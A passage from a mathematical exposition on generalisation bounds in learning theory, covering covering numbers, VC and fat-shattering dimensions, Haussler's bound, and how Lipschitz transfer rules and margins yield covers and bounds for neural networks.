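where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ is the set of members within $\varepsilon$ of $f$.

Xavier Fernique proved in 1974 that a constant times this integral bounds the expected supremum of any Gaussian process from above. Michel Talagrand proved in 1987 that a smaller constant times the integral is a lower bound. Entropy gives no such two-sided result. Li and Xu show that, at any single scale, the best choice of $\pi$ gives essentially the covering number again. The improvement comes from taking the supremum outside the integral, so that a function with a large integrand at one scale can have a small one at another.

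Li and Xu drop the outer supremum from the integral to assign a complexity to a single trained network. They also prove that the expected largest gap of a class is at least of the order of the Fernique–Talagrand integral on the sample divided by $\sqrt{n\ln n}$, minus a correction of at most the order of $1/\sqrt{n\ln n}$. For most classes, however, finding a good $\pi$ is much harder than bounding a covering number, and Dudley's integral remains the usual tool.

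## Which classes have small covers

Covering numbers on the sample largely determine the worst generalisation gap in a class. For a class of binary classifiers, the VC dimension alone is enough to bound the L1 covering number at every scale, whatever the sample size or distribution.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

Let $F$ be a class of functions with values 0 and 1. The growth function $\Pi_F(n)$ is the largest number of patterns of values that $F$ produces on any set of $n$ points. $F$ shatters a set of $n$ points if it produces all $2^n$ patterns on that set. The VC dimension of $F$ is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

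Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold outputs 0 at the left point of a pair and 1 at the right point. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. In $p$ dimensions, Wellner gives $p+1$ for half-spaces and for balls, and $2p$ for boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

The half-space result follows from linear algebra. The functions $w\cdot x+b$ form a vector space of dimension $p+1$, so for any $p+2$ points there is a non-zero vector $a$ with $\sum_ia_if(x_i)=0$ for every such $f$. We can choose the sign of $a$ so that some $a_i$ is positive. A function that is positive exactly where $a_i>0$ would make this sum positive, so no half-space produces that pattern.

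The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that a class of VC dimension $d$ satisfies, for $n\ge d$,

$$\Pi_F(n)\le\sum_{j=0}^d\binom nj\le\Big(\frac{en}d\Big)^d.$$

The number of label patterns a class can produce on $n$ points either equals $2^n$ for every $n$ or eventually grows no faster than a power of $n$. With VC dimension $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, a class produces at most $2.7\times10^{23}$ of the $10^{301}$ possible patterns.

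The proof shows that any set of patterns shatters at least as many subsets of the points as it has members, counting the empty subset. Two or more patterns must disagree at some point, and their values there split them into two groups. By induction, each group shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. If only one group shatters a subset, the full set shatters it too. If both groups shatter a subset $T$, the full set shatters both $T$ and $T$ with the chosen point added. The full set therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two groups' counts added together. Since the class shatters no subset with more than $d$ points, the number of patterns is at most the number of subsets with $d$ points or fewer.

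The set of patterns is itself a cover, even in the maximum norm. Its entropy is at most $d\ln(en/d)$, which is much smaller than $n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

### Haussler's bound

Counting patterns gives an entropy that still grows with $n$. In L1 distance this growth disappears. David Haussler proved that every class of VC dimension $d$ satisfies

$$N_1(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n})\le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}\varepsilon\Big)^d$$

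for every sample and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side contains neither $n$ nor the distribution, and the same bound holds for distances averaged under $D$. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the entropy is at most 50, whether there are a thousand points or a billion. Counting patterns gives 54 for a thousand points and 192 for a billion.

An early version appeared in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991) as a bound on packings. If a set of binary vectors of length $n$ has VC dimension $d$, and any two of its members differ in at least $k$ places, then it has at most $(cn/(k+d))^d$ members for some constant $c$. *Shallow Packings* points out that well-separated points in a $d$-dimensional cube obey a bound of the same form.

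The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ cannot be smaller in general. For example, the class that splits the sample into $d$ equal blocks and uses a separate threshold on each has VC dimension $d$. For large $n$, a volume comparison shows that its covers must have at least about $(1/(4e\varepsilon))^d$ members.

Wellner proves a slightly weaker bound, due to Dudley in 1978, by sampling from the sample:

1. Take a largest packing at scale $\varepsilon$, with $m$ members. Any two of them differ at a random sample point with probability above $\varepsilon$.
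2. Draw $k$ points at random. A given pair agrees on all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k\le e^{-k\varepsilon}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so with $k\ge2\ln m/\varepsilon$ the expected number of pairs that agree everywhere is below 1. Some draw therefore separates every pair.
3. On those $k$ points the packing produces $m$ different patterns, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives $m\le(ek/d)^d$.
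4. Since $k$ depends on $m$ only through $\ln m$, we can solve for $m$. The result is at most $(13\ln(3e/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^d$.

The entropy bound no longer depends on the original $n$, but it now includes the factor $\ln(3e/\varepsilon)$. In the example above, it is 72 instead of 50.

Haussler removed this factor by not requiring the draw to separate every pair. Suppose we draw $k=4d/\varepsilon$ points and pick a member of the packing at random. In a class of VC dimension $d$, the member's values at the first $k-1$ points nearly determine its value at the last one, leaving an average variance of at most $d/k=\varepsilon/4$. But two members that agree on the first $k-1$ points still differ at a new point with probability above $\varepsilon$. If the first $k-1$ points produced fewer than $m/2$ patterns, too many members would share a pattern and the remaining variance would exceed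 $\varepsilon/4$. So there are at least $m/2$ patterns, and $m\le2(4e/\varepsilon)^d$. Taking $k=2(d+1)/\varepsilon$ gives the constants in Haussler's bound.

Haussler's bound may not improve a generalisation bound that uses a single cover. For half-spaces in nine dimensions ($d=10$), with 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and the losses shifted by 1/2, the single-cover bound on the gap is 0.143 with Haussler's covers and 0.136 with one vector for each pattern. Haussler's bound helps in chaining, because it supplies the entropy of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ that gives the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$.

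### Real-valued functions and the pseudo-dimension

The pseudo-dimension extends shattering to real-valued functions by assigning a level to each point. The pseudo-dimension of $F$ is the largest $m$ for which there are points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and levels $y_1,\dots,y_m$ such that, for every subset $S$ of $\{1,\dots,m\}$, some $f$ in $F$ has $f(x_i) > y_i$ exactly when $i \in S$.

The pseudo-dimension of a function class is the VC dimension of the regions under the functions' graphs. For functions with values in $[0,1]$, the average of $|f(x)-g(x)|$ is the probability that a random height, uniform on $[0,1]$, falls between the two graphs at a random $x$. The L1 distance between two functions therefore equals the L1 distance between their regions, so Haussler's bound holds with $d$ equal to the pseudo-dimension.

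The pseudo-dimension ignores how far the functions rise above the levels, which makes it far too large for some classes. Linear predictors $w\cdot x$ on $\mathbb{R}^p$ have pseudo-dimension $p$ no matter how small the limit $B$ on the length of $w$ is, because tiny weights can put the outputs on either side of zero. With a million weights and $B=1$, Haussler's bound on the entropy at scale 0.05 is about 5 million, far above the dimension-free bound for the same predictors.

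### Shattering with a gap

The fat-shattering dimension fixes this by requiring a gap. A class shatters $m$ points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with gap $t$ if there are levels $h_i$ such that, for every pattern of 0s and 1s, some $f$ in the class satisfies $f(x_i)\ge h_i+t$ where the pattern has a 1 and $f(x_i)\le h_i$ where it has a 0. The largest such $m$ is $\mathrm{fat}(t)$. Some papers call half of this gap the scale.

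For linear predictors with inputs of length at most 1, suppose that the class shatters $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with gap $t$. Write a pattern as signs $b_i=\pm1$, and let $w_b$ and $w_{-b}$ be weights that produce the pattern and its opposite. Then $b_i(w_b-w_{-b})\cdot x_i\ge t$ at every point, and summing gives

$$mt\le(w_b-w_{-b})\cdot\sum_ib_ix_i\le2B\,\Big\|\sum_ib_ix_i\Big\|.$$

If the signs $b_i$ are random, the mean squared length of $\sum_ib_ix_i$ is at most $m$, so some choice of signs gives a length of at most $\sqrt m$. Therefore $m\le4B^2/t^2$. With $B=1$ and $t=0.1$, the class shatters at most 400 points, even in infinitely many dimensions, and 400 orthogonal unit vectors attain this bound.

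The dimension $p$ does not appear because the Euclidean length of a signed sum of $m$ vectors grows only like $\sqrt m$. In other norms, the length can grow faster. *The shattering dimension of sets of linear functionals* shows that in infinite-dimensional spaces this growth rate, known as the Rademacher type, determines the shattering dimension.

Increasing functions from the real line to $[0,1]$ are another example. They have infinite pseudo-dimension, because an increasing function can pass just above or just below each level in a rising sequence, in any pattern. But with gap $t$, each level must be at least $t$ above the one before it, so $\mathrm{fat}(t)$ is at most $1/t$.

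### From fat shattering to covers

Mendelson and Vershynin, in *Entropy and the Combinatorial Dimension*, proved that for functions bounded by 1 and any distribution,

$$N_2(\varepsilon)\le\Big(\frac2\varepsilon\Big)^{K\,\mathrm{fat}(c\varepsilon)},\qquad0<\varepsilon<1,$$

where $K$ and $c$ are absolute constants. Since $N_1\le N_2$, the bound also holds for L1 covers. For linear predictors with $B=1$ it recovers the dimension-free bound, with an entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The theorem does not specify $K$ and $c$, so it gives rates but no numerical bounds.

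A matching lower bound holds for a suitable distribution. If a class shatters $m$ points with gap $t$, then some set of at least $e^{m/8}$ of the $2^m$ patterns differ pairwise on at least a quarter of the points. The corresponding functions are at least $t/2$ apart in L2 distance on those points, so any cover at a scale below $t/4$ has at least $e^{m/8}$ members. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) gives both inequalities, with examples in which each is tight, so the factor $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$ between them cannot be removed in general.

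The proof of the upper bound resembles that of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Any large packing has a point at which the functions' values spread out enough to split the packing into two groups with a gap between them. Repeating the split within each group gives a binary tree with at least $\sqrt m$ leaves for a packing of $m$ functions. Once the values are rounded to a grid, the number of pairs of a point set and its levels that the class shatters is at least the number of leaves. If there are many such pairs, one of the point sets must be large. Selecting points at random then removes the dependence on $n$, as in Dudley's proof.

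Earlier results were weaker or needed more assumptions. Talagrand's 1992 version contained an unspecified power of the logarithm and required some regularity conditions. Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, derive packing bounds from the error of a general-purpose learning algorithm. In the maximum norm, the bound must still depend on $n$, as thresholds show, but *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies* gives an entropy bound in which $n$ appears only as $n$ divided by the fat-shattering dimension.

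### The exact condition for uniform convergence

For one fixed distribution, the entropy on the sample decides whether uniform convergence happens at all. Suppose that the losses in $G$ lie between 0 and 1 and that $G$ meets the usual measurability condition. Then the largest absolute gap tends to 0 as $n$ grows if and only if, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\frac{\ln N_1(\varepsilon,G,z_{1:n})}n\to0\quad\text{in probability.}$$

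Wellner credits the theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, to Pollard, and to Giné and Zinn, who published it between 1981 and 1984.

One direction follows from the one-cover bound, $\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\ln N_1/n}$. If the condition holds, the square root tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the limit of the complexity is at most $\varepsilon$. This is true for every $\varepsilon>0$, so the complexity tends to 0, and so does the largest gap.

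For the other direction, suppose that at some scale the probability that the entropy exceeds a fixed multiple of $n$ does not tend to 0. Mendelson and Vershynin's theorem, applied to the sample, then shows that the class shatters a fixed fraction $a$ of the sample points with a fixed gap $t$. Whatever the random signs on those points, some function in the class follows them, so the Rademacher complexity is at least $at/2$. By the reverse symmetrisation inequality, the expected largest difference between the sample mean and the true mean does not tend to 0. The original proofs came before Mendelson and Vershynin's theorem, and Wellner uses Sudakov's inequality instead.

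Whether a class meets the condition depends on the input distribution. Wellner illustrates this with convex sets in the plane. For any finite set of points on a circle, the polygon with those points as corners contains no other point of the circle, so the class has infinite VC dimension. Uniform convergence fails when inputs are uniform on the circle. It holds when inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region of the plane, where most points of a large sample lie inside the polygon spanned by the rest.

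Uniform convergence at the same rate for all distributions requires more. For binary classes, it is equivalent to finite VC dimension. For bounded real-valued classes, *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, by Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, characterises it through a generalised Sauer lemma. *Entropy, dimension and the Elton-Pajor Theorem* states the condition as $\mathrm{fat}(t)$ being finite for every $t>0$.

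None of these conditions gives a useful bound at a particular $n$. Any network with $P$ weights of 32 bits each satisfies them, because the class is finite. But the entropy from counting weight settings is about $22P$, which is small compared with $n$ only if there are far more than 22 examples per weight.

### One parameter can be too many

The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of parameters. Half-spaces in $p$ dimensions have $p+1$ parameters and VC dimension $p+1$, but the classifiers that output 1 when $\sin(tx)>0$ have a single parameter $t$ and infinite VC dimension.

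To see this, take the points $x_i=2^{-i}$ for $i=1,\dots,n$ and choose any bits $b_1,\dots,b_n$. Let

$$t=\pi\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^nb_j2^j\Big).$$

In the product $tx_i$, the terms with $j>i$ are whole multiples of $2\pi$ and do not affect the sine. The term with $j=i$ contributes $\pi b_i$, and the remaining terms add up to strictly between 0 and $\pi$. Therefore $\sin(tx_i)$ is positive if $b_i=0$ and negative if $b_i=1$, so the class shatters the points. For example, $b=(1,0)$ gives $t=3\pi$, with $\sin(3\pi/2)=-1$ and $\sin(3\pi/4)\approx0.71$.

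If the inputs have a continuous distribution, the class shatters almost every sample of any size, not just specially chosen points. Some function in the class therefore fits purely random labels perfectly, but its population error is still 1/2.

The parameter can do this because its binary digits encode the labels, and a real number can have unlimited digits. But if $t$ is restricted to the range from 0 to $T$ and inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output at each sample point switches at most $T/\pi$ times as $t$ increases, so the class produces at most about $2nT/\pi$ patterns. With $T=1{,}000$ and 10,000 points, the entropy is at most 16.

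### The VC dimension of neural networks

Each unit of a neural network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. In a piecewise linear network this function consists of a few straight pieces. The usual choice is the ReLU, $\max(0,u)$. Let $P$ be the number of weights, including the constants, and $L$ the number of layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of any such network lies between

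$$c\,PL\ln(P/L)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,PL\ln P$$

for constants $c$ and $C$. Unless $L$ is almost as large as $P$, both are of order $PL\ln P$.

The proof of the upper bound fixes $n$ inputs and lets the weights vary. The input to each first-layer unit is linear in the weights, and its sign determines whether the ReLU is on or off. The signs across all $n$ inputs divide the space of weights into regions. Within one region, every first-layer output is a fixed linear function of the weights, so the inputs to the second layer are polynomials of degree 2. The signs of these polynomials divide each region further, and the process repeats through the layers, with the degree rising by one each time.

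Warren's lemma limits the number of pieces, because $m$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $w\le m$ variables have at most $2(2emD/w)^w$ sign patterns. At layer $i$, the variables are all the weights in layers 1 to $i$, because changing an early weight can switch units on or off in any later layer. The sum of the exponents therefore counts first-layer weights $L$ times and last-layer weights once. With equal layers, this sum is $P(L+1)/2$, which gives the factor $L$. The logarithm of the number of patterns is at most of order $PL$ times a logarithm. Shattering $n$ points requires $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ is at most of the same order.

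If the units instead output only 0 or 1, their outputs are constant within each region, so the outputs of later layers do not depend on earlier weights there. The VC dimension is then at most of order $P\ln P$, regardless of depth. In ReLU networks, weights near the input contribute more to the bound than weights near the output.

The lower bound uses the same trick as the sine example. Bartlett and colleagues build a network with many weights, each storing a string of labels in its binary digits, and the network reads out the digit that matches the input. Deeper networks can read longer strings, up to a length of order $L\ln(P/L)$, so the number of stored labels is of order $PL\ln(P/L)$. The network is specially built, and others of the same size can have a smaller VC dimension.

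These bounds also apply to the pseudo-dimension. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) explains that a network's pseudo-dimension is at most the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more weight, which are used to subtract the level $y$ from the output. For outputs clipped to $[0,1]$, Haussler's bound then gives an entropy of order $PL\ln P\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. This is small compared with $n$ only if the examples far outnumber the weights, but many trained networks have more weights than examples.

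## How a cover of one class gives a cover of another

The pseudo-dimension bound for networks applies to covers of their outputs, but the one-cover bound requires a cover of the losses. A few transfer rules convert a cover of the outputs into a cover of the losses. The same rules build covers of complicated classes from covers of simple ones.

### From predictors to losses

Suppose the loss is $K$-Lipschitz in the prediction, so that $|\ell(s,y)-\ell(t,y)|\le K|s-t|$ for every label $y$. Take an L1 cover of the predictors at scale $\varepsilon/K$ and replace each vector $v$ in it with the vector of losses $\ell(v_i,y_i)$. If $v$ is within $\varepsilon/K$ of $f$, then

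$$\frac1n\sum_i|\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(v_i,y_i)|\le\frac Kn\sum_i|f(x_i)-v_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

The new vectors therefore cover the loss class at scale $\varepsilon$, and there are no more of them than before:

$$N_1(\varepsilon,G,z_{1:n})\le N_1(\varepsilon/K,F,x_{1:n}).$$

The same step works in L2 and in the maximum norm. *Learning with Non-Convex Truncated Losses by SGD* (2018) applies it to losses that level off when the error is large. One such loss is the capped squared error, which *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses for regression. With the cap at 1, its slope never exceeds 2, so a cover of the predictors at half the scale is enough. Without a cap, the slope is $2|s-y|$, so no single $K$ works unless the predictions and labels are bounded.

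### Sums, maxima and products

Let $V$ cover $F_1$ at scale $\varepsilon_1$ and $W$ cover $F_2$ at scale $\varepsilon_2$. By the triangle inequality, the vectors $v+w$ with $v\in V$ and $w\in W$ cover the sums $f_1+f_2$ at scale $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. There are at most $|V|\,|W|$ such vectors, so the entropy of the class of sums at this scale is at most $\log|V|+\log|W|$.

For products, write

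$$f_1f_2-vw=f_1(f_2-w)+w(f_1-v).$$

For products of functions from two classes, if all functions take values between $-B$ and $B$ and we clip the cover vectors to that range, the error is at most $B(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$. The cover sizes again multiply. Without the bound $B$, a large value of one factor could magnify a small error in the other.

*Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* gives a rule for combining $k$ functions in any way that changes the result by at most $L$ times the largest change in any of the $k$ values. Taking the maximum is an example with $L=1$. In the maximum norm, covers of the $k$ classes at scale $\varepsilon/L$ give a cover of the combined class at scale $\varepsilon$. The rule uses the finer scales $\varepsilon/(L\sqrt k)$ in L2 and $\varepsilon/(Lk)$ in L1, because the approximations to the $k$ functions may be wrong at different points. If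 each of ten approximations is wrong on a different 1% of the sample, their maximum can be wrong on 10%. For sums, the rule uses a finer scale than necessary. A sum of $k$ functions has $L=k$, so the rule requires L1 covers at scale $\varepsilon/k^2$, but the triangle inequality shows that $\varepsilon/k$ is enough.

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) uses both the product rule and the sum rule to cover weight matrices. A matrix of rank $r$ is the product of two thin matrices, one with $r$ columns and the other with $r$ rows, so covers of the thin matrices give a cover of the products. Consider 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of rank at most 10 that do not lengthen any vector. At scale 0.1, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, this cover has an entropy of about 111,000. The volume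 argument for a ball containing these matrices gives 4.2 million, because a matrix in the ball has a million free entries, while the two thin matrices have 20,000 in total.

Trained matrices rarely have exactly low rank, so Sakai and Imaizumi split each one into a low-rank part that contains its strongest directions and a remainder whose entries are small overall. They cover the two parts separately and add the covers. Moving more directions into the first part raises its rank but shrinks the remainder, and the best split balances the two entropies.

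### One function inside another

Let $f$ come from an inner class $F$ and $g$ from an outer class $H$ whose members are all $K$-Lipschitz. Sakai and Imaizumi prove the rule for the composition $g(f(x))$ as follows.

Take a cover $V$ of $F$ at scale $\varepsilon_1$ on the sample. Each $v$ in $V$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and these numbers are the points at which the outer functions receive their inputs. For each $v$, take a separate cover $W_v$ of $H$ at scale $\varepsilon_2$ on the points $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Given $g$ and $f$, choose $v$ close to $f$, and then choose $w$ in $W_v$ close to $g$ on those points. At each sample point,

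$$|g(f(x_i))-w_i|\le|g(f(x_i))-g(v_i)|+|g(v_i)-w_i|\le K|f(x_i)-v_i|+|g(v_i)-w_i|.$$

The total error is at most $K\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ in any of the three norms. The number of vectors is at most $|V|$ times the size of the largest $W_v$.

For example, let the inner functions be $w\cdot x$ with ten weights, where $w$ and $x$ have length at most 1, and clip their outputs to $[0,1]$. Let the outer functions be the 1-Lipschitz functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$. At scale 0.05, the inner entropy is at most $10\ln41\approx37.1$ and the outer entropy is at most 23.9, so the compositions have entropy at most 61 at scale 0.1. The outer cover is accurate on the whole interval, so it works for every $v$.

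### Covering the weights

Many classes have a fixed form and differ only in their weights. Suppose the weight vector $w$ has $p$ entries and length at most $R$, and that

$$|f_w(x)-f_v(x)|\le L\|w-v\|$$

for every input $x$ and all weight vectors $w$ and $v$ in the ball. A cover of the ball at scale $\varepsilon/L$ then gives a cover of the functions at scale $\varepsilon$. The volume argument used earlier for linear predictors bounds its size:

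$$N_\infty(\varepsilon)\le\Big(1+\frac{2RL}\varepsilon\Big)^p.$$

A square grid of weights with spacing $2\varepsilon/(L\sqrt p)$ works too, but it adds up to about $\frac12\ln p$ to the entropy per weight.

The entropy is proportional to the number of weights but depends on $R$, $L$ and $\varepsilon$ only through a logarithm. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) uses this fact. At initialisation, no layer in its networks increases the length of any vector, and training may move the layers by a total distance of up to $\beta$. If the loss is $\lambda$-Lipschitz in the output, it is $\lambda e^\beta$-Lipschitz in the weights. Because of the logarithm, the factor $e^\beta$ adds only $\beta$ to the entropy per weight.

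### Where transfer fails

Without a Lipschitz condition, two classes with small covers can have a composition with no finite cover. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) give an example in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, with inner functions $wx$, where $w$ and $x$ are between 0 and 1, and the single outer function $1/y$. The inner class has an L2 cover with at most $\lceil2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ members, and the outer class has a cover with one member. But at $x=1/2$ the composition equals $2/w$, which can be any number above 2, so no finite set comes within $\varepsilon$ of all its values.

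Classification has a similar problem when the labels are $\pm1$ and the sign of a predictor's score is the predicted label. The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses zero, so no Lipschitz constant applies. Suppose that for every pattern of signs on the sample, the class contains a function whose scores have those signs and are all exactly $\pm10^{-6}$. The zero vector covers all these scores at scale $10^{-6}$, even in the maximum norm. But the functions produce all $2^n$ patterns of right and wrong answers, so the bound for their 0–1 losses is vacuous.

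This difficulty does not arise when the intermediate values come from a finite set. If the inner functions output only 0 or 1, a sufficiently fine maximum-norm approximation determines their outputs exactly, so no error passes to the outer function. The composition then has a cover no larger than the number of inner output patterns times the size of the largest outer cover. This is why the VC argument for networks of 0/1 units could count patterns layer by layer without limiting the weights.

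Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani propose adding Gaussian noise to the inner function's outputs. If two outputs are a distance $\delta$ apart and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the distributions of the noisy outputs have a total variation distance of at most $\delta/(2\sigma)$. Applying the same function to both cannot increase that distance, so the expected value of any outer function with range $[0,1]$ changes by at most $\delta/(2\sigma)$, even if the function is discontinuous. In their bound for sigmoid networks, $\sigma$ appears only inside a logarithm. In experiments on MNIST, noise with $\sigma = 10^{-240}$ was enough to improve on earlier uniform bounds. However, the bound applies to the noisy network's average output and still grows with the number of weights.

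### Margins and the ramp loss

The more common repair replaces the jump in the 0–1 loss with a slope. With labels $\pm1$ and score $s(x)$, the margin of an example is $m=y\,s(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. For a chosen $\gamma>0$, the ramp loss is

$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }m\le0,\\1-m/\gamma&\text{if }0<m<\gamma,\\0&\text{if }m\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

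It is $1/\gamma$-Lipschitz, so a cover of the scores at scale $\gamma\varepsilon$ gives a cover of the ramp losses at scale $\varepsilon$. It is also never below the 0–1 loss, and it is positive only for margins below $\gamma$. Combining these facts with uniform convergence for the ramp losses gives

$$\text{population error}\le\text{share of the sample with margin below }\gamma\;+\;\text{bound on the ramp-loss gap}.$$

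The factor $1/\gamma$ makes the cover larger, and correct predictions with small margins now count as errors. Increasing $\gamma$ shrinks the cover but counts more correct predictions as errors. If $\delta$ is divided among a fixed list of values of $\gamma$, as before, $\gamma$ can be chosen from that list after seeing the data.

How much the factor increases the entropy depends on the kind of cover. With a cover of the weights, reducing $\gamma$ tenfold adds about $\ln10\approx2.3$ to the entropy for each weight. With the dimension-free covers of linear predictors, whose entropy is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same reduction multiplies the entropy by about 100.

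Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constant by ten but changes no predictions. Only the ratio $L/\gamma$ matters, so a margin means little unless it is compared with the scale of the scores. For example, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* found that in training runs of AlexNet, an image classifier, an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing that upper bound by the margins removed the growth.

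### Several outputs

A classifier with $k$ classes outputs $k$ scores, and its margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A cover now involves two norms. One combines the approximation errors in the $k$ scores at a single input, and the other combines the results across the $n$ inputs, as L1, L2 and the maximum norm did before.

If no score changes by more than $a$, the correct score and the highest of the others each change by at most $a$, so the margin changes by at most $2a$. The ramp loss is therefore $2/\gamma$-Lipschitz in the maximum norm over the scores, regardless of the number of classes. A cover of the predictors gives an L1 cover of the losses at scale $\varepsilon$ if the largest score error at each input, averaged over the sample, is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/2$.

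In a composition, errors in the inner cover must be measured in the norm in which the outer function is Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant can vary greatly with the norm. The pooling row of the table uses a result from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Max-pooling outputs the largest value in each of several windows, and a change to one input can affect the output of every window that contains it.

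| Map | Lipschitz constant, Euclidean norm | Lipschitz constant, maximum norm |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReLU applied to each coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Max-pooling, each input in nine windows | 3 | 1 |
| Orthogonal 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with entries $\pm1/32$ | 1 | 32 |
| Margin | $\sqrt2$ | 2 |

The weight rule also requires $L$ to bound the change in the score vector, measured in the norm that the next step uses. For the multiclass ramp loss, the maximum norm is enough.

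Another method is to cover each of the $k$ scores separately and combine the covers. The sizes of the covers multiply, so if the function class for each score has the same entropy, the combined entropy is $k$ times as large. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use this method to extend bounds for single outputs to whole layers. It gives a large entropy bound for a network whose scores share most of their weights, because it counts the shared weights $k$ times, while covering all the weights together counts them once.

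### An example with 100 weights

Consider a two-class predictor with one score, whose weights lie in the unit ball in $p$ dimensions. Suppose the score is 10-Lipschitz in the weights and the margin is $\gamma=0.1$. The ramp loss is then 10-Lipschitz in the score, and so 100-Lipschitz in the weights. A cover of the ball at scale 0.001 therefore gives a cover of the losses at scale 0.1. This takes at most $2{,}001^p$ weight vectors, so the entropy is at most $p\ln 2{,}001\approx 7.6p$.

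With $p=100$ the entropy is about 760. For $n=60{,}000$ examples, the size of MNIST's training set, the one-cover bound gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S\le0.1+\sqrt{\frac{2\times760}{60{,}000}}\approx0.1+0.16=0.26.$$

The bound on the gap is twice this, plus 0.005 for 95% confidence, or about 0.52. This is below 1, but even with 600 examples per weight it guarantees nothing better than guessing on balanced classes. Changing the scale to 0.004 and subtracting 1/2 from every loss lowers the bound to 0.20. Dudley's integral does not help here, because its constants give a Rademacher bound of about 0.65.

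With 10,000 weights, the entropy is about 76,000. The square-root term alone is then about 1.6, so the bound is vacuous. Even after changing the scale and shifting the losses, the bound on the gap is about 1.8. Getting the same result as with 100 weights would take 6 million examples. At the original scale of 0.1, the bound on the gap exceeds 1 at about 620 weights.

### Constants for cases that never occur

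The main weakness of these rules is that they use a worst-case Lipschitz constant. In the weight rule, $L$ must hold for every input and every pair of weight vectors in the ball, including weights that training would never reach. The composition rule requires slightly less, since $K$ only has to hold at values that the inner functions and their stand-ins take on the sample. But this still covers the values of every inner function, and the trained inner function's values may be far from most of them.

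For a network with ReLU units, the usual bound on the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is the product over the layers of the largest factor by which each weight matrix stretches a vector. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes this product as easy to compute but typically loose. One reason is that the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has a factor of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together stretch nothing. Stacking ten such pairs gives a product of $10^{20}$ for a network whose true constant is 1.

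Another reason, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that the product is valid for any 1-Lipschitz activation and does not use the fact that the slopes of a ReLU lie between 0 and 1. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) computed upper and lower estimates for trained networks of different sizes. The upper estimate, which multiplies the layers' constants, did not meaningfully decrease as the networks grew. The lower estimate, based on the slopes of the whole network, matched how well the networks withstood small malicious changes to their inputs.

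Overstating the constant $L$ has a limited effect on bounds that come from a cover of the weights. In the example with 100 weights, overstating $L$ by a factor of 1,000 raises the Rademacher bound from 0.26 to 0.32. With 10,000 weights, reducing $L$ from 10 to 1 only lowers the square-root term from 1.6 to 1.3, because the term depends mainly on the number of weights. Covers based on the size of the weights instead of their number are far more sensitive to $L$. If their entropy grows like $(L/\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor of 1,000 multiplies it by a million. Sakai and Imaizumi expect their bounds for transformers to be numerically vacuous, partly because of such constants. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani found that bounds based on Lipschitz constants can be worse than classical VC bounds.

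The class must be fixed before anyone sees the sample, so it is not valid to measure a smaller constant at the trained weights and put it into the formula. *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019) works around this by altering the functions so that each becomes constant once its intermediate values exceed preset limits. The composition rule then no longer has to allow for steep behaviour outside those limits, although the cover sizes still multiply.

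The set of weights can also be restricted to those visited during training. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews such bounds, some of which need a Lipschitz constant only on that set. The visited set depends on the sample, so these bounds need an extra term or a stability assumption to control that dependence.

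## Covering a whole deep network through its weight norms

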